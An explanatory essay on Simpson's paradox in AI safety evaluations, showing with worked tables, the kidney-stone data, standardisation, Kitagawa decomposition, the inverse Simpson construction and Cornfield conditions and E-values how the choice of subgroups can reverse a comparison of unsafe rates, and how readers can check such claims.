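# Can a developer reverse a safety comparison by choosing which subgroups to report?

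## How a safety comparison is calculated, and how subgroups can change it

A safety comparison between two AI systems usually compares two percentages. Testers give each system a set of prompts, count the responses that break a rule (such as usable instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at a minority), and divide by the number of prompts. The system with the lower percentage ranks as safer. Each percentage pools many kinds of prompt, but anyone with the underlying data can also compare the systems on one kind at a time. Those comparisons can differ from the overall one or even reverse it. Statisticians have known about this reversal for more than a century and now call it Simpson's paradox.

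Suppose a developer tests its new model on 1,000 prompts and counts 90 unsafe responses. For a rival's model it has results on a different set of 1,000 prompts, with 168 unsafe responses. It announces that the new model is safer, at 9% against 16.8%. A critic takes the same 2,000 responses, separates the English prompts from those in other languages, and gets the following (the figures are invented):

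| | New model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 40 of 800 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Prompts in other languages | 50 of 200 (25%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| All prompts | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 168 of 1,000 (16.8%) |

All the counts are correct. The rival's model fails less often both in English and in other languages, but it fails more often overall because 800 of its 1,000 prompts were in the languages in which both models do badly. Here the critic used the division by language against the developer. A developer with a poor overall figure might similarly look for a way to divide the same data, or a selection of subgroups to report, that puts its own model ahead. How far that can work depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how the testers ran the test.

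### Unsafe rates, subgroups and reversals

Each percentage in the table is an unsafe rate, the share of test prompts, miles or other units on which a system does what the evaluation counts as a failure. A subgroup is a part of the test data that shares some property, such as prompts in one language or one category of harm. A split divides all the test data into subgroups that do not overlap. English and "other languages" form a split, but English and French would not if the test also had prompts in Hindi. The mix is each subgroup's share of the total. In the example, the new model's mix is 80% English and 20% other languages, and the rival's is 20% English and 80% other languages.

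The critic found a full reversal, in which one system is safer overall but the other is safer in every subgroup of a split. In a partial reversal, the system that is less safe overall is safer in at least one subgroup. Partial reversals can easily occur in ordinary test results. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored models on ten domains of risk. Although the share of safe responses ranged widely, from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R, no provider led in all ten domains.

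An unsafe rate also depends on how testers count successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined published "attack success rates", which are unsafe rates from tests where someone tries to trick a model into meeting a harmful request. One of the studies it examined reported 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. But the new attack had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the counting rule alone could produce a large gap.

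Measured failure rates also depend on the judge, the person or program that decides which responses are unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss failures in one model and see false ones in the other. Choosing different subgroups can't fix a comparison like this, because the two rates don't measure the same thing.

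### The overall rate as a weighted average

Once the counting is sound, a simple formula connects the overall rate to the subgroup rates. Take a split into k subgroups. Let r₁ be a system's unsafe rate in the first subgroup and w₁ the share of its prompts that fall there, and so on for the others. The overall rate R is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ, where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ = 1.

So the overall rate is the average of the subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the mix. The new model's overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%, and the rival's is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.8%.

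It follows that an overall rate can never lie outside the range of the subgroup rates behind it. More usefully, the formula also shows when a full reversal is impossible. Let the second system have rates s₁ to sₖ. If both systems have the same mix, the gap between their overall rates is

w₁(r₁ − s₁) + w₂(r₂ − s₂) + … + wₖ(rₖ − sₖ).

When both systems have the same mix of subgroups and the second is safer in every one, every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive and the second system is safer overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the general version of this result. A full reversal can happen only when the mixes differ.

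### The kidney-stone example

A well-known real case comes from medicine. The rates in it are successes and not failures, which changes nothing in the arithmetic. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery, succeeded in 289 of 350 patients, and open surgery in 273 of 350. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, set out the same patients by the size of their stones:

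| | Keyhole surgery | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 234 of 270 (87%) | 81 of 87 (93%) |
| Large stones | 55 of 80 (69%) | 192 of 263 (73%) |
| All patients | 289 of 350 (83%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |

Keyhole surgery has the higher success rate overall but the lower rate for both small and large stones. This happens because small stones are easier to treat and made up 77% of the keyhole cases but only 25% of the open ones. Across the two operations together, treatment succeeded in 88% of small-stone cases and 72% of large-stone cases. According to the essay *Confounding*, doctors tried to avoid open surgery, which has a higher risk of complications, except in patients with very large stones. Keyhole surgery therefore got the easier cases, and its overall success rate mostly reflects results for small stones.

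Karl Pearson described effects of this kind in 1899, and Udny Yule did so in 1903. Edward Simpson published his paper on them in 1951, and Colin Blyth named the paradox after Simpson in 1972 (Dai and Wang, 2025, *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*). Simpson's own example was milder than a reversal. The treatment did better among both men and women, but treated and untreated patients recovered equally often overall.

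### Standardisation

If unequal mixes distort the comparison, one remedy is standardisation, which means recalculating both systems' overall rates with one common mix. The idea is older than the paradox. In *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, Keiding and Clayton (2014) trace it to the actuary Neison, who in January 1844 objected to comparisons of mortality between English districts whose populations differed in age.

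Lu (2023), in *Causal Confirmation Measures*, describes the step for kidney stones: imagine that the numbers of small and large stones stay the same whichever operation the patients have, and replace each treatment's own weights with those of all the patients together. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%). The standardised success rates are then

- open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%
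- keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

Open surgery now leads by about five points, where before it trailed by about five. (Whether the standardised or the original figure should guide a decision depends on how the subgroup variable relates to the choice of treatment. Here the size of the stone came first and influenced that choice.)

A method that Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 shows how much of the original gap came from each source. Write r and w for the rates and mix of one system, and s and v for those of the other. The gap between the overall rates is the sum, over all subgroups, of two terms:

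Suppose a subgroup has rates r and s on the two sides of the comparison, and makes up shares w and v of their totals. It contributes rw − sv to the difference between the overall rates. That contribution is the sum of (r − s) × (w + v)/2, the part due to different rates, and (w − v) × (r + s)/2, the part due to different mixes.

In the kidney stone example, keyhole surgery's overall success rate was 4.57 percentage points higher. Its easier mix of cases added 9.94 points, and its lower success rates within subgroups subtracted 5.37. Readers can do the same calculation for a safety comparison if the developer publishes the rate and the number of prompts for each subgroup.

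The comparison could use a common mix other than that of all 700 patients. Open surgery would lead by 4.3 points if every patient had large stones and by 6.4 points if every patient had small ones. Any other common mix gives a lead between those two figures. Open surgery stays ahead whichever mix is used, but only because it does better in both subgroups. If each system does better in at least one subgroup, the common mix can determine which one comes out ahead. According to Keiding and Clayton, Kitagawa warned that no single summary figure can replace a close look at the subgroup rates.

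### Three choices open to a reporter

Someone who wants a different answer from the same test can change the mix, leave subgroups out, or divide the data in another way.

A developer can reverse a comparison without concealing any results by changing the mix of requests in the test. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes how this works in tests that contain both harmless and harmful requests. A permissive model does well when most requests are harmless, and a cautious model does well when most are harmful. In an invented example, the permissive model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and wrongly answers 20% of harmful ones, while the cautious model wrongly refuses 15% and wrongly answers 5%. If 90% of the requests are harmless, the permissive model fails on 3.8% of the test and the cautious model on 14%. If only 10% are harmless, the figures are 18.2% and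 6%. The two models fail equally often when about 54% of the requests are harmless.

Neither mix is false, and both models face identical prompts each time. The combined figure also treats a wrongly refused recipe and a wrongly answered request for a weapon as equally bad, which is another judgement about weights. Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher faced the problem of choosing a mix in 1915, when they compared death rates. Different standard populations gave different answers, and someone could usually object to any one of them. Chouldechova and colleagues would have testers specify the distribution of prompts as part of what they are measuring, which would at least let readers dispute the choice.

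Leaving subgroups out is a cruder method, and it works even when the comparison reverses in only some subgroups. In the comparison of 20 models, twelve had a perfect score in at least one domain, so any of their developers could truthfully advertise a domain with no unsafe responses. None of the six best models responded safely to a majority of the prompts on privacy and impersonation, so omitting that domain from a table would make all six look safer.

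A developer can also leave out every subgroup and publish only the overall figure. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined how training a language model to be less biased on one attribute affects its other biases. Overall, the other biases seemed not to get worse. When the researchers separated the test items by context, they found that bias on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had worsened significantly in ambiguous contexts. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, which is a loose use of the term because the harm disappeared in the total but did not fully reverse, though that distinction may not matter much to a user in one of the affected groups.

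Dividing the data in another way can look the most respectable of the three because it leaves no results out. Keiding and Clayton's history describes an early case. In 1882 the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard asked whether doctors died sooner than other men of the same age. He counted 341 deaths among doctors between 1815 and 1870, against 301 expected from the national death rates for each age, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the rural districts, the expected number rose to 392, which made the doctors look healthy. The finer division reversed the overall result, even though rural doctors had more deaths than expected (74 against 53). Westergaard remarked that both methods looked correct.

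Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that a division would rarely reverse a comparison by accident, with a chance of no more than about 3% in tables drawn at random. That figure offers little reassurance here, because a developer can try dividing by many properties, such as language, topic, prompt length or style of attack, until one reverses the comparison. The developer doesn't have to rely on luck either, because for almost any gap between two rates there is some split that reverses it in every subgroup, although those subgroups may not correspond to anything a reader would recognise.

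## Why some split reverses almost any gap

A developer looking for such a split needs to know only which responses were unsafe. Suppose testers give model A 100 prompts and model B a different 100, and count 10 unsafe responses from A and 20 from B. B's developer could sort the 200 responses like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy subgroup | 5 of 95 (5.3%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |
| Hard subgroup | 5 of 5 (100%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
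| All prompts | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

B now has the lower unsafe rate in both subgroups. B's developer put five of A's failures and none of A's safe responses in the hard subgroup, so A's unsafe rate there is 100%. The same subgroup contains all 20 of B's failures and 20 of B's safe responses, so B's rate is 50%. In the easy subgroup, A has its other five failures and B has none. Each response appears exactly once, and the totals still match the testers' counts.

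Percus and Percus (2008) named this trick in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)*. The ordinary paradox, in which merging results reverses them, works only with some data. They give the example of Xinlay, a drug that had failed to beat a placebo in two trials. Its maker proposed pooling the trials, which would have put the drug ahead, but the regulator's panel recognised the problem and refused. The inverse paradox starts from the merged results and looks for a way to divide them that reverses the comparison, and Percus and Percus show that one nearly always exists. The idea is older than their paper, and the published version, *How to Win Without Overtly Cheating* (2010), cites J. Zidek's *Maximal Simpson-Disaggregation of 2 × 2 Tables* (1984).

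### Building a less suspicious split

Rates of 0% and 100% would make most readers wonder how the developer chose the subgroups. Percus and Percus describe a way to avoid them, which begins by making the gap disappear. Choose a low unsafe rate λ, below both models' overall rates, and a high one μ, above both. Any rate between λ and μ is a weighted average of the two. Each model can therefore fail at exactly λ in the easy subgroup and exactly μ in the hard one, provided it has the right mix. A model with overall rate R needs this share of its responses in the easy subgroup:

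(μ − R) / (μ − λ).

Percus and Percus suggest putting each of the two rates near the middle of its available range "in order to allay suspicion". For overall rates of 10% and 20%, that means about 5% and 60%. The formula then puts ten elevenths of A's responses and eight elevenths of B's in the easy subgroup. With 1,100 responses from each model, the counts come out whole:

| | Model A | Model B | Model A after a small adjustment |
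|---|---|---|---|
| Easy subgroup | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 55 of 1,010 (5.4%) |
| Hard subgroup | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 55 of 90 (61.1%) |
| All prompts | 110 of 1,100 (10%) | 220 of 1,100 (20%) | 110 of 1,100 (10%) |

In the first two columns, the models are equally safe in both subgroups, and A's overall lead comes entirely from its mix of easy and hard responses. In the last column, the developer puts B ahead in both subgroups by moving only ten of A's responses, five of them unsafe, from the hard subgroup to the easy one. That 50% unsafe rate is higher than the easy subgroup's and lower than the hard subgroup's, so the move raises A's unsafe rate in both.

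Sometimes nobody has to invent such a split. Percus and Percus give a simplified version of a well-known dispute over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in which 41 of 100 men and 29 of 100 women were admitted. One department admitted 20% of its applicants and the other 50%, and each admitted men and women at the same rate. The gap arose because 70 of the women applied to the stricter department, compared with 30 of the men. Anyone could have checked which department each person applied to before the decisions came out.

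Suppose model A fails less often than model B overall, but B fails less often in each of two subgroups. Both models must then fail less often in one subgroup than A does overall, and more often in the other than B does overall. In at least one subgroup, A's failure rate is at or below its overall rate. B's rate there is lower still, so it is below A's overall rate and further below B's own. B's rate in the other subgroup must therefore exceed its overall rate, and A's rate there is even higher. So a split into two subgroups of roughly equal difficulty can't fully reverse a large gap.

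### How many failures a reversal needs

Testers count whole responses, so the shares in the formula may be impossible to match in a small test. If model A has the lower overall unsafe rate, splitting the responses into two subgroups reverses the comparison exactly when each subgroup contains responses from both models and model B has a strictly lower unsafe rate in both subgroups.

For B to beat A in both subgroups, A must have at least one failure in each, since B's failure rate can't be below 0%. B must also have at least one safe response in each, since A's failure rate can't be above 100%. The reversal therefore requires at least two failures from A and two safe responses from B.

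A full reversal requires at least two failures from the better model, A, and at least two safe responses from the worse model, B, and these counts are also sufficient. Suppose the hard subgroup contains one of A's failures and none of its other responses, along with all of B's failures and one of B's safe responses. A's unsafe rate there is 100%, and B's is lower. The easy subgroup contains everything else, so A has at least one failure there and B has only safe responses. A therefore has the higher unsafe rate in both subgroups.

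A split can reverse even a very large gap. Suppose A fails on 2 of 10,000 prompts and B fails on 4,999 of another 10,000. B's developer puts one of A's failures in a subgroup with 9,998 of B's responses, including all of B's failures. In that subgroup, A's unsafe rate is 100% and B's is 50%. In the other subgroup, A has one failure in 9,999 responses and B has none in two. A's unsafe rate is at least twice B's in both subgroups, yet overall A fails 0.02% of the time and B almost half the time. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Colin Blyth's general limit. If one system's rate is at least δ times the other's in both subgroups, its overall rate can still be close to 0 while the other's is close to 1/δ.

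Using more subgroups makes the requirement stricter, because each subgroup must contain at least one failure from A and one safe response from B. If no split into two subgroups reverses a comparison, no split into more subgroups does either.

The condition matters most when the safer model almost never fails. If A has no failures, its unsafe rate is 0% in every subgroup, so B's rate can't be lower in any of them. B's rate must also be higher in at least one, since its failures must belong to some subgroup. This is why no choice of subgroups can reverse the perfect domain scores in the comparison of 20 models.

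A developer has slightly more options when the safer model fails once. Say A fails once in 1,000 prompts and B fails 50 times in another 1,000. B's developer can define a subgroup that contains A's failure, B's 50 failures and one of B's safe responses, so that A's failure rate there is 100% and B's is 98%. Neither model fails in the other subgroup. B only ties there, so the reversal isn't complete, but its developer could truthfully write that B was "never worse and sometimes better".

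Requiring both models to appear in each subgroup also prevents another way of reversing the gap. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) presents software that searches for reversals, using a definition that skips any subgroup in which one side has no records. Under that definition, the developer needs only A's single failure to reverse the gap. The developer puts A's 999 safe responses in a subgroup that contains nothing from B, which leaves only A's 1 failure in 1 response to compare with B's 50 in 1,000. Readers of a subgroup table should check that every row has figures for both systems.

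Being impossible to reverse doesn't make a comparison reliable. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0 failures in 20 against 1 in 20, yet no split can reverse it. Some splits can reverse a result of 200 failures in 10,000 against 2,000 in 10,000, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance. A larger or harder test usually gives better evidence about which model is safer, but it also makes the safer model more likely to fail at least twice, which a reversal requires.

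### Statistical tests don't expose the trick

Percus and Percus also give an example in which the subgroups sound natural. Two hospitals treat the same deadly disease, and someone divides the patients by their condition on arrival. The figures are recoveries, so higher is better:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived in good shape | 870 of 900 (96.7%) | 590 of 600 (98.3%) |
| Arrived in poor shape | 30 of 100 (30%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) |
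| All patients | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

If doctors recorded each patient's condition on arrival, this is a good reason to prefer hospital B. But Percus and Percus point out that the line between good and poor shape is fuzzy, and that someone with only the totals could have planned a very similar table.

One might hope that a test of statistical significance would tell the two cases apart. The usual method divides a gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance. For success rates p and q, in samples of n and m patients, the result is

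(p − q) / √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m ).

A gap of more than about 2 standard errors conventionally counts as significant. Hospital A's overall lead is 6.3 standard errors, and hospital B's leads are 2.1 for patients in good shape and 4.3 for those in poor shape. Percus and Percus print 2.24, 1.7 and 7.9 for these gaps, which do not follow from their own formula. They also give hospital B's recovery rate for patients in poor shape as 0.55, when 210 of 400 is 0.525. On the printed figures, hospital B's lead for patients in poor shape looks far more secure than hospital A's overall lead. On the corrected figures, the overall lead has the most support, though all three gaps pass the usual threshold.

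A more extreme split of the same totals produces a stronger reversal. One subgroup contains 50 of the patients who died at hospital A and 300 of hospital B's patients, including all 200 who died there. The other contains everyone else. In the first subgroup, 100 of hospital B's 300 patients recovered and none of hospital A's 50 did, which gives B a lead of about 12 standard errors. In the second, all 700 of hospital B's patients recovered, compared with 900 of hospital A's 950, which gives B a lead of about 7. The standard error formula is rough when a rate is 0% or 100%, but both gaps would be statistically significant under any sensible test.

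These results come from how someone sorted the patients, not from chance. A significance test of this kind is valid only if nobody used the outcomes to assign patients to subgroups. If somebody did, a high score shows only how thoroughly they sorted the patients by outcome.

Even with a natural subgroup variable, statistical significance doesn't show which figure to believe. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an invented trial in which 369 of 709 treated patients recover, against 152 of 328 untreated ones. The treatment's lead is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. But among men, 48 of 200 treated patients recover against 73 of 218 untreated, and among women, 321 of 509 against 79 of 110. Both gaps favour no treatment and are significant at the same level.

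### Reversing the result again

If a developer publishes a reversal, a critic may be able to reverse the comparison again. Dai and Wang prove that the conclusion can flip every time someone adds another factor to the analysis, however many factors there are. Each factor is a property with two values, so adding one splits every existing subgroup in two.

In their geometric proof, an arrow on a graph represents a system's results, with failures measured to the right and successes upwards, so a steeper arrow means a higher success rate. Splitting the data replaces the arrow with two shorter ones, laid end to end, that reach the same point. One of them can be flatter than the original as long as the other is steeper.

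In Dai and Wang's example, system A succeeds 80% of the time and system B 60%, which gives arrows at about 76 and 56 degrees. They replace A's arrow with two at 14 and 83 degrees, and B's with two at 28 and 86.5 degrees. B's arrow is now steeper than A's in both subgroups. Each subgroup again contains one arrow per system, so they can repeat the step inside it with A and B swapped.

Converted into unsafe rates, and with A's figure first in each pair, their example runs as follows:

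| Factors | Subgroups | Unsafe rates, A against B (%) | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 / 40 | A |
| One | 2 | 80.0 / 65.1; 11.0 / 5.8 | B in both |
| Two | 4 | 89.0 / 94.2; 21.7 / 37.5; 53.1 / 72.5; 1.5 / 3.0 | A in all four |
| Three | 8 | 98.5 / 97.0; 46.9 / 27.5; 79.1 / 63.8; 12.0 / 6.3; 91.7 / 84.5; 31.1 / 16.8; 71.2 / 50.8; 0.8 / 0.4 | B in all eight |

Dai and Wang conclude that big data may not guarantee correct inferences. Their proof shows that adding detail needn't bring an analyst closer to the truth. But it gives no reason to expect repeated flips in practice, because they chose the probabilities at each stage to produce the next flip.

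A test also has a finite number of responses, so it can't be split indefinitely as probabilities can. By the third factor, one of the eight subgroups holds only about 0.2% of A's cases, or two or three responses in a test of 1,000. Under the counting rule, a fifth reversal would also need at least one of A's failures in each of 32 subgroups, which is impossible in a test like the first one in this section, where A failed ten times.

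A critic can reverse the comparison without subdividing the developer's subgroups, by splitting the same cases another way. The older encyclopedia entry describes a treatment that looks worse for both historians and geographers but better for both men and women, although the patients are the same people. Any comparison with enough failures and successes can be split to favor either model, whether or not the overall result is right. The existence of a reversing split is therefore no evidence about which model is safer, because such facts of arithmetic "carry no empirical significance by themselves", in the entry's words.

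### From an arbitrary split to a kind of prompt

To persuade anyone, B's developer would have to present the two subgroups as two kinds of prompt, but the construction gives little basis for that. The developer could fill in the table at the start of this section only after reading the responses, because five of A's responses are in the hard subgroup for being unsafe. This makes the subgroup response-defined, meaning that it depends on what a model did rather than on what the tester asked.

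In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) discuss the same problem in programs that make decisions about people. They point out that any program that makes mistakes looks unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it got wrong. They compare this to overfitting, in which a rule matches the accidents of one set of data and then fails on the next. The developer's split is an extreme case, because no one can tell whether a new prompt counts as easy or hard until the model has answered it.

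Kearns and colleagues would let auditors examine a very large number of groups, not just a few broad ones, provided that the groups are defined by rules set in advance over recorded attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes, an auditor has 2^d combinations to protect, but the data needed to estimate all their rates to a given accuracy grow only in proportion to d. An auditor with enough data can therefore examine many groups and still expect the results to hold for new cases. If someone draws the groups around the errors afterwards, the auditor can't expect this, however much data there is.

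The construction also assigns each model's responses to subgroups separately. If A and B received nearly identical requests for help with picking a lock, one might go into the easy subgroup and the other into the hard one, depending on which model answered and how. The developer needs this freedom because if both models answered the same 100 prompts, and both answers to each prompt went into the same subgroup, the models would have the same mix of easy and hard prompts and a full reversal would be impossible.

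That leaves the problem of finding a name. Percus and Percus imagine a litigant who first finds the most favourable split and then tries to "use ingenuity to characterize the subsets thus obtained". With enough recorded properties, ingenuity can go a long way. Eight yes-or-no facts about each prompt give 256 possible combinations, more than the 200 responses in the first example, so a long enough list of combinations might describe almost any split of them. But a reader would probably balk at a subgroup of "short medical prompts without a question mark, plus long legal ones written in the past tense", and there would be no reason to expect the reversal to recur on fresh prompts. (Percus and Percus also see an honest use for the method. A split that reverses a result may point to a real property that nobody had thought to record.)

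Evidence on how often ordinary, named properties produce reversals seems to conflict. *In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) found few reversals in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. It examined how answers to one of 119 opinion questions varied with answers to another, first across all respondents and then within groups defined by one of 12 demographic questions. Of 84,118 combinations, 594 produced errors. The rest contained 19 reversals, or about one in 4,400, and many of those were statistical noise.

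Yang and colleagues found far more reversals: 3,880 in a census dataset with eight attributes, 18,330 in a set of about three million loan applications, and 1,464,250 in health records with 35 attributes. Their search was much wider than Downey's. It compared any two values of any attribute within every smaller population that the other attributes could define, such as people with one particular education and occupation. It also counted cases in which the two sides tied in some subgroups. Between 20% and 48% of the reversals in each dataset had at least one duplicate, because different descriptions often match the same records. A developer who lists several reversals may therefore be describing the same one in different ways.

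Yang and colleagues also tested how fragile the reversals were by repeatedly changing 5% of the outcomes at random. Reversals in larger populations survived more often. Most of these reversals would still be of limited use to B's developer. An unrestricted search will find reversals somewhere, but the developer has to reverse the headline result, and a reversal among long medical prompts doesn't change that result. Downey's low rate is probably a better guide to the chance that splitting by any one named property will reverse the headline result, although he compared trends in opinion, not the failure rates of two systems.

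A few of Downey's reversals had a clear explanation. Across all respondents, people who prayed more were more likely to support a gun law, but among men and among women separately, they were less likely to support it. Women prayed considerably more than men and supported the law more, so the people who prayed most were mainly women. Sex could reverse the trend only because it was related to both answers. In a safety comparison, the equivalent would be a prompt property that affects how often models fail and is much more common in one model's prompts than in the other's.

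## How strong a subgroup variable must be to cause a reversal

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how much more common a property must be in one group than in another, and how strongly it must affect an outcome, to explain the difference in that outcome between the groups. They were answering R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that the same genes might dispose people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, so smoking might not cause the disease. Fisher had some evidence from studies of twins. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports that smoking habits differed distinctly in 51% of fraternal pairs but only 24% of identical pairs, so genes probably did influence smoking.

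Cornfield and his colleagues replied that if smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, a hormone could account for all of the difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nothing in the twin data suggested a relationship that strong. According to Schield, Fisher never replied.

### Cornfield's conditions

Suppose model B's unsafe rate is R times model A's, and someone claims that language explains the whole gap. On this account the two models fail equally often in English, at a rate e, and equally often in other languages, at a higher rate h. If other languages make up a share p of B's prompts and a share q of A's, then

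R = [ph + (1 − p)e] / [qh + (1 − q)e].

Under Cornfield's conditions, the property must be at least R times as common in B's data as in A's (p/q ≥ R), and it must multiply the unsafe rate by at least R (h/e ≥ R).

The condition on h/e follows from averaging. B's overall rate can't exceed h and A's can't be lower than e, so their ratio can't exceed h/e. For the condition on p/q, Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, uses Pappus of Alexandria's proof that (a + c)/(b + d) always lies between a/b and c/d. Here the two fractions simplify to p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q). The second is below 1 because B has the larger share of other languages, so R can't exceed p/q.

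If the unsafe rate is 10% for A and 20% for B, then R = 2. Languages other than English can explain this gap only if they are at least twice as common among B's prompts as among A's and at least double the unsafe rate. If either condition is only just met, the rest of the data must be extreme. For example, if other languages make up 25% of A's prompts and 50% of B's, they explain the gap only if both models have unsafe rates of 0% in English and 40% in other languages. If other languages only double the unsafe rate, from 10% to 20%, then all of A's prompts must be in English and none of B's.

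The relevant ratio compares how common the property is in each model's data. It is easy to calculate a different ratio by mistake, one that compares a model's share of the prompts with the property to its share of the prompts without it. Suppose B answered 100,000 prompts, 60% of them in languages other than English, and A answered 100, 20% of them in other languages. The property is three times as common in B's data, so the relevant ratio is 3. But B answered 99.97% of all the prompts in other languages and 99.8% of those in English, so the other ratio is close to 1. Leppälä points out that this second ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1 however much more common the property is in one model's data, and Schield notes that Fisher's twin figures were of this less useful kind.

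### The joint bound and the E-value

Since a property that barely meets one condition must far exceed the other, it makes sense to combine them. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, do this with a single formula. Write m for p/q, the ratio of the shares, and f for h/e, the ratio of the failure rates. Then

R ≤ mf / (m + f − 1).

For a property with two values the proof is short. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier formula by e gives

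R = [1 + mq(f − 1)] / [1 + q(f − 1)].

With m and f fixed, this grows as q grows. But q can't exceed 1/m, because mq is B's share and a share can't exceed 1. Substituting q = 1/m into the formula gives the bound. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the bound also holds for a property with any number of values, or for several properties combined. In these cases, m is the largest ratio of shares for any value, and f is the largest ratio of failure rates between any two values.

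For a gap of R = 2, the bound gives these minimum strengths:

| How many times as common the property is in B's data (m) | How many times it must multiply the unsafe rate (f) |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 22 |
| 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.25 |

The row in which the two strengths are equal gives the E-value, a common summary of how much hidden imbalance a result can withstand. Its formula is

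R + √(R(R − 1)),

which is 2 + √2, or about 3.4, for R = 2. At least one of the two strengths must reach the E-value, or the property can't explain the gap. Reaching it isn't sufficient. For R = 3 the E-value is 5.45, and a property with m = 5.5 and f = 3.1 passes that test and both of Cornfield's. Its joint bound is only 2.24, so it still can't explain a threefold gap.

The bound makes Fisher's genetic explanation for the link between smoking and lung cancer look weaker than Cornfield's conditions did. In the study that Ding and VanderWeele use, smokers had 10.73 times the risk of lung cancer. A gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 would meet Cornfield's conditions exactly, but it would account for a risk ratio of only 5.63. Both figures would have to be about 21 to account for the full 10.73.

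Even the joint bound understates how strong the effect of a two-valued property must be, unless all of B's prompts have the property. The exact requirement is f = 1 + (R − 1)/(p − Rq), where p and q are the shares of B's and A's prompts that have the property. If R = 2 and other languages make up 60% of B's prompts and 20% of A's, they are three times as common in B's, and the table gives a fourfold effect on the unsafe rate as the minimum. The exact minimum is sixfold, for example an unsafe rate of 5% in English and 30% in other languages.

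The same example works in percentage points. When the property explains the whole gap, the gap equals (p − q) × (h − e), which here is 40 points times 25 points, or 10 points. Cornfield and his colleagues derived this equation but wrote that it "leads to no useful conclusion". Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, found a use for it. Since the two differences multiply to give the gap, at least one of them must be as large as its square root. For a gap of 10 points that is about 32 points, and for a gap of 1 point it is still 10. (The requirement weakens when the property has more than two values, which isn't true of the bound on ratios.)

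The measured gap may partly reflect chance, so Ding and VanderWeele recommend repeating the calculation for the end of the confidence interval closest to no difference. With 1,000 prompts per model, unsafe rates of 10% and 20% give a 95% interval for R of about 1.6 to 2.5, and the E-value for 1.6 is 2.6. With 100 prompts per model, the interval extends just below 1, so the data are compatible with no gap and the E-value gives no assurance against a reversal.

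An E-value also doesn't show whether a property of the required strength exists. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse it, but add that papers without E-values often don't discuss unmeasured differences between the groups at all. This was apparently true of 52 of 69 comparable papers. A factor that multiplies a risk by 3.4 is strong in medicine but may be quite ordinary in safety tests. In the comparison of 20 models described earlier, some models had perfect scores in one domain and failed on most prompts in another. So a reader who wants to know whether a property could explain a gap should probably first check how common the property is in each model's data. If it is equally common in both, m is 1 and so is the bound, however strongly the property affects failure.

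### Why a full reversal needs more

All of these thresholds are for a tie, in which the models turn out equally safe once the property is taken into account. In a full reversal B is safer in every subgroup, so it is also safer after standardisation with any common mix. If B's standardised unsafe rate is T times A's, with T below 1, the property has to account for a ratio of R/T and not just R. Replacing R with R/T in the E-value formula gives the strength required:

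| B's overall unsafe rate, relative to A's | Strength needed for a tie | Strength needed to put B 20% below A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 1.5 times | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 times | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 times | 9.5 | 12.0 |

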